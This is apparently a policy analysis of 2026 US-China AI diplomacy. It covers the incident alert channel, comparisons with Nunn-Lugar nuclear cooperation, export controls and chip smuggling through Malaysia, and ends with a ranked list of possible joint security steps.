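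The governments also differ on what the talks are for. China's account of the summit mentions jointly preventing the misuse of AI and keeping it under human control (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026)). Three days after the visit ended, a Chinese spokesman said China wanted the United Nations at the center of AI governance (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026)). A program limited to the two countries could fit between these positions because it would not need a UN agency or a global rule.

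### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to set up the alert channel and to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad.

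Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The same day, Trump spoke against strong regulation of AI.

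It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the leaders discussed AI there. But neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of officials. In October, China's foreign ministry declined to give a date and referred a reporter to the responsible departments (华尔街见闻, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

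The table compares how each government described the three summits. The Chinese account of Shenzhen comes from Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026).

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | A planned protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models | Constructive exchanges, and an agreement to hold talks between the governments |
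| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | The same, with a call to prevent misuse jointly and keep AI under human control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military action, and undefined "minimum guardrails" | More contact and coordination, preventing AI risks, and keeping AI under human control |

### What an alert channel could do

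Lonergan describes the September agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and may reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The agreement does not limit either country's AI, and neither side can verify or enforce it.

The nearest nuclear precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of certain dangers. These included any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The state whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless.

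The AI channel has no published equivalent of either rule. The White House has not defined what counts as an incident, and by 17 November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If a model under test in California broke into a hospital network in Shanghai, a warning would help the hospital and reassure Beijing that the attack was not deliberate. But officials might spend hours deciding whether an attack on one hospital was a national security event.

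Theft of model weights is a harder case. Suppose criminals copy an American model that is unusually good at breaking into power grids. If Washington alerted Beijing, Chinese engineers could protect their grid, but Chinese intelligence would also learn that criminals had a copy, which might be easier to steal than the company's. Washington could reduce this risk by describing the kind of attack to expect without naming the model or the thieves. A Russian warning about stolen uranium would have carried less of this risk, because the United States already had plenty of uranium.

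The channel will also be useless if either side declines to answer it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined. CBS News reports in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the September summit also produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications. That promise suggests that both governments know the existing links are inadequate.

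Contact between officials is the only element of Nunn-Lugar clearly present between the United States and China. Shared testing practice may follow if the dialogue keeps to Bessent's agenda. The two governments have announced no security budget, equipment, site visits or agreement on legal liability, and no joint work by the engineers who protect model weights. The contact is also narrower than it was in the 1990s, when American laboratory specialists worked directly with staff at Russian sites.

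### Which subjects analysts consider safest

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall and colleagues, offers a way to choose topics for joint work. They note that American and Chinese researchers already cooperate on AI, so they ask which kinds of work are too risky because they make a rival more capable, expose secrets or let a participant do harm.

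They ask this question about four research areas: verification, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as those for responding to an incident. Infrastructure is the shared technical systems that make AI safer to use, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

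Verification and protocols are the areas best suited to cooperation between rivals. A device that checks what a chip has run does not make any model more capable, and the two sides have a reason to build it together because neither will trust it unless both have examined it. Two governments can write an incident procedure without giving each other access to a model or a data center. Evaluations are harder to share safely, because testers may have to reveal what their best models can do. Shared infrastructure can give a rival a way into the systems that depend on it.

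The same questions apply to protecting model weights, although it is not one of the four areas. Security advice would probably add little directly to a rival's AI capabilities, but it could expose a good deal of sensitive information, and a visiting specialist would have an unusually good opportunity to do harm. Help at a working site therefore looks riskier than either of the two favoured areas. General guidance on limiting staff access is much closer to a shared protocol.

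RAND's 2025 advice on engaging China implies a similar order, with risk management and incident reporting first and technical subjects later, if at all. The September agreement largely follows that order, because the governments chose an incident channel before any technical exchange. Bessent's plan to share testing practice goes further. Officials could safely compare who reviews test results, how long a review takes and what would delay a release. Exchanging the tests themselves would raise RAND's objection that a test for cyberattack skills can also serve as training material.

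The proposals also differ on who should conduct the talks. Sandia's 2025 study favours a role for the American national laboratories, which have decades of experience discussing sensitive security work with rivals. That experience would help with a joint exercise or a measuring device. But the laboratories don't own the leading AI models, and their role in designing nuclear weapons would make Chinese officials wary and revive congressional suspicions from the Cox Report era. AI company security staff know the systems better but have more commercial secrets to lose. A mixed group would be best, with the laboratories setting the meeting rules and the companies supplying most of the engineers.

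The governments first need a common vocabulary. Ahead of the September talks, the consultant Paul Triolo expected them to try to agree on basic terms such as "frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. How they define that term would determine which companies an agreement covers. A definition based on computing power could leave out a cheaper model that is just as good at breaking into networks, while a definition based on test results would require the governments to agree on the tests.

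### The case for keeping the lead

Some Americans would rather deny China technology than help it with security. Bessent, who is running the talks, considers the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use against computer systems. He also thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own AI chips. On this view, chips are the one advantage that Washington can protect by law, and helping a rival run its laboratories better would waste that advantage.

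China's record strengthens the argument against American funding for security at Chinese AI companies. American agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, smugglers have moved chips on a large scale, and China's intelligence law lets the state demand a company's help. A Chinese engineer who learned how an American company protects its weights might have to tell people whose job is to steal those weights. Many of the best Chinese models are also open-weight, so an American donor would have less to protect in China than it had in Russia. American money would therefore reduce theft only slightly, with a real risk of helping Chinese intelligence.

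Export controls have limits too. If Epoch AI's middle estimate is right, about a third of China's AI computing power was smuggled. Losing that third through perfect enforcement would set China back by about five months (ln 1.5 ÷ ln 2.5, or 0.44 years), assuming its computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, as worldwide sales of AI chips recently have. That delay would be useful in a close race, and the existing controls presumably hold China back by more. But even with those controls, the leading Chinese open-weight models are only a few months behind in general ability, and a lead that short doesn't protect Americans from criminals who download a Chinese model.

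Beijing objects to the controls on principle. Asked on 16 November about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles around it (曾 (2026), *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Beijing also has a practical complaint. Washington wants to know more about Chinese AI but will not discuss the restriction that matters most to China, and it tightened that restriction three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

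American officials reply that the controls protect national security and should not be traded for an alert system. They also worry, reasonably, that China would use safety talks to reopen the subject. China can answer that the controls are self-defeating. Bessent acknowledged a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, and said that China was trying to build its own. The United States will lose both sales and leverage if Chinese chips improve, but if they remain years behind, as Bessent expects, the controls will have achieved much of what their supporters wanted.

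A government can deny a rival technology and still cooperate with it on security. In 1998 and 1999 Washington imposed sanctions on Russian institutes that it accused of helping Iran's missile and nuclear programs, while continuing to pay for locks and alarms at other Russian sites. The case for denial is a convincing reason not to pay for Chinese security or send advisers into laboratories. It is a much weaker reason to reject an alert channel, which gives China no chips and little technical knowledge and can help an American company stop an attack sooner.

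The Shenzhen summit also showed that such limited contact can survive an espionage scandal. Shortly before the summit, a newspaper report linked Nvidia's chief executive at the time to a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the accusation groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to think company secrets were compromised. Bessent said the leaders did not discuss the matter. Espionage charges ended the exchange between the nuclear laboratories in 1999, but that exchange involved scientists visiting each other's institutions, which the 2026 contact did not.

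### Helping third countries instead

The old roles of donor and recipient fit better where a country hosts advanced chips but has too few people to inspect or protect them. Congress set a precedent for extending the program to new countries in 2003, when it allowed Nunn-Lugar money to be spent outside the former Soviet Union. The first such project destroyed a small stock of chemical weapons in Albania.

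Malaysia is a good candidate because it has many new data centers and appears often in accounts of chip smuggling. In February 2025 prosecutors in neighbouring Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers, probably containing Nvidia chips, that had gone on to Malaysia. In July Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or tranship American AI chips. This gives it a legal basis for stopping diversion, but inspectors still have to find smugglers who don't apply for permits.

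A proposal from 2025 would have the United States help Malaysia screen for diverted chips. Some of this screening requires no access to a data center. Suppose a company registered two months ago orders 2,000 H100s. In ordinary servers, those chips need about 2.5 megawatts before cooling, so if the company's building has a half-megawatt connection, the chips are probably going elsewhere. An official could find out the connection's capacity from the electricity company in an afternoon. The United States could train officials to make such checks, give them lists of suspect buyers, and pay for software to compare Malaysia's customs records with those of other countries.

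The rest requires inspectors. The US Commerce Department reportedly had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia in 2025. An officer who visited two sites a week for 45 weeks would make 90 visits a year and have no time for anything else. Ten Malaysian teams of two, working at the same pace, could make 900. At $100,000 per inspector, the teams would cost $2 million a year, about the price of 64 H100s in 2025. They would need to arrive without warning and check the chips' identities electronically, because smugglers have fooled inspectors with dummy servers.

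Malaysia could afford $2 million itself, but it has less reason to pay than the United States, because a chip that leaves for China does Malaysia little direct harm. Under the donor and recipient test, a subsidy can therefore change what Malaysia does. But Malaysia would also have to weigh the reaction of China, a major trading partner. Kazakhstan wanted to get rid of its uranium, whereas Malaysia wants data centers and may not want to scare off their customers. The most persuasive American offer would probably be reliable access to chips for sites that pass inspection, with the training as an extra.

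Screening for diversion would also make China the target of the program instead of a partner in it. Protecting the data centers from thieves would serve both countries, because Chinese companies use them too. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives to train a model on rented Nvidia chips. A criminal who broke into such a site might steal Chinese model weights as easily as American ones. Washington and Beijing could each pay to train the host country's guards and network staff without seeing each other's systems. New American limits on renting chips abroad may reduce the number of sites that serve both countries, which would weaken this common interest.

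### Possible joint steps

The steps below are ordered roughly from least demanding to most intrusive. The order and conditions are inferences from evidence on nuclear cooperation and AI security, not part of any agreement.

1. **Define an incident.** Officials agree on a short list of examples, including theft of weights with hazardous capabilities. This works if a duty officer can apply the list at night without asking a minister.
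2. **Staff the alert channel and test it every week.** It works if someone with authority answers during a crisis, and if neither side treats a warning as an admission of guilt.
3. **Compare published security practice.** Engineers discuss protection against criminals and disgruntled employees. They have to keep to material that lawyers have cleared, and leave out the defences meant for each other's intelligence services.
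4. **Compare testing practice.** Each side explains when it tests models and who can delay a release. The condition is that the most dangerous test questions stay at home.
5. **Rehearse a theft.** Mixed teams respond to the imaginary loss of an imaginary model. Company security staff have to take part, since diplomats would not be the ones to notice a real theft.
6. **Train security staff in third countries.** The host must want the protection for its own reasons, and the training must be separate from American efforts to stop chips reaching China.
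7. **Build verification devices together.** Engineers use older chips at a test site. Each side must be free to take randomly chosen devices apart and try to cheat the rest.
8. **Let an auditor confirm one fact about a company's security.** An example is whether every copy of a retired model is offline. The company has to consent, and both governments have to trust the auditor.
9. **Admit foreign specialists to a site of low commercial value.** A store for discontinued models would be a sensible first choice. The visit needs export licences, and someone has to accept the cost of a leak in advance.
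10. **Pay for security at a rival's working laboratory.** This makes sense only if the rival would not pay for it, a theft would hurt the donor more than the rival, and the donor can check what its money bought. Between the United States and China, the last condition plainly does not hold today, and the first two hold at most in special cases.
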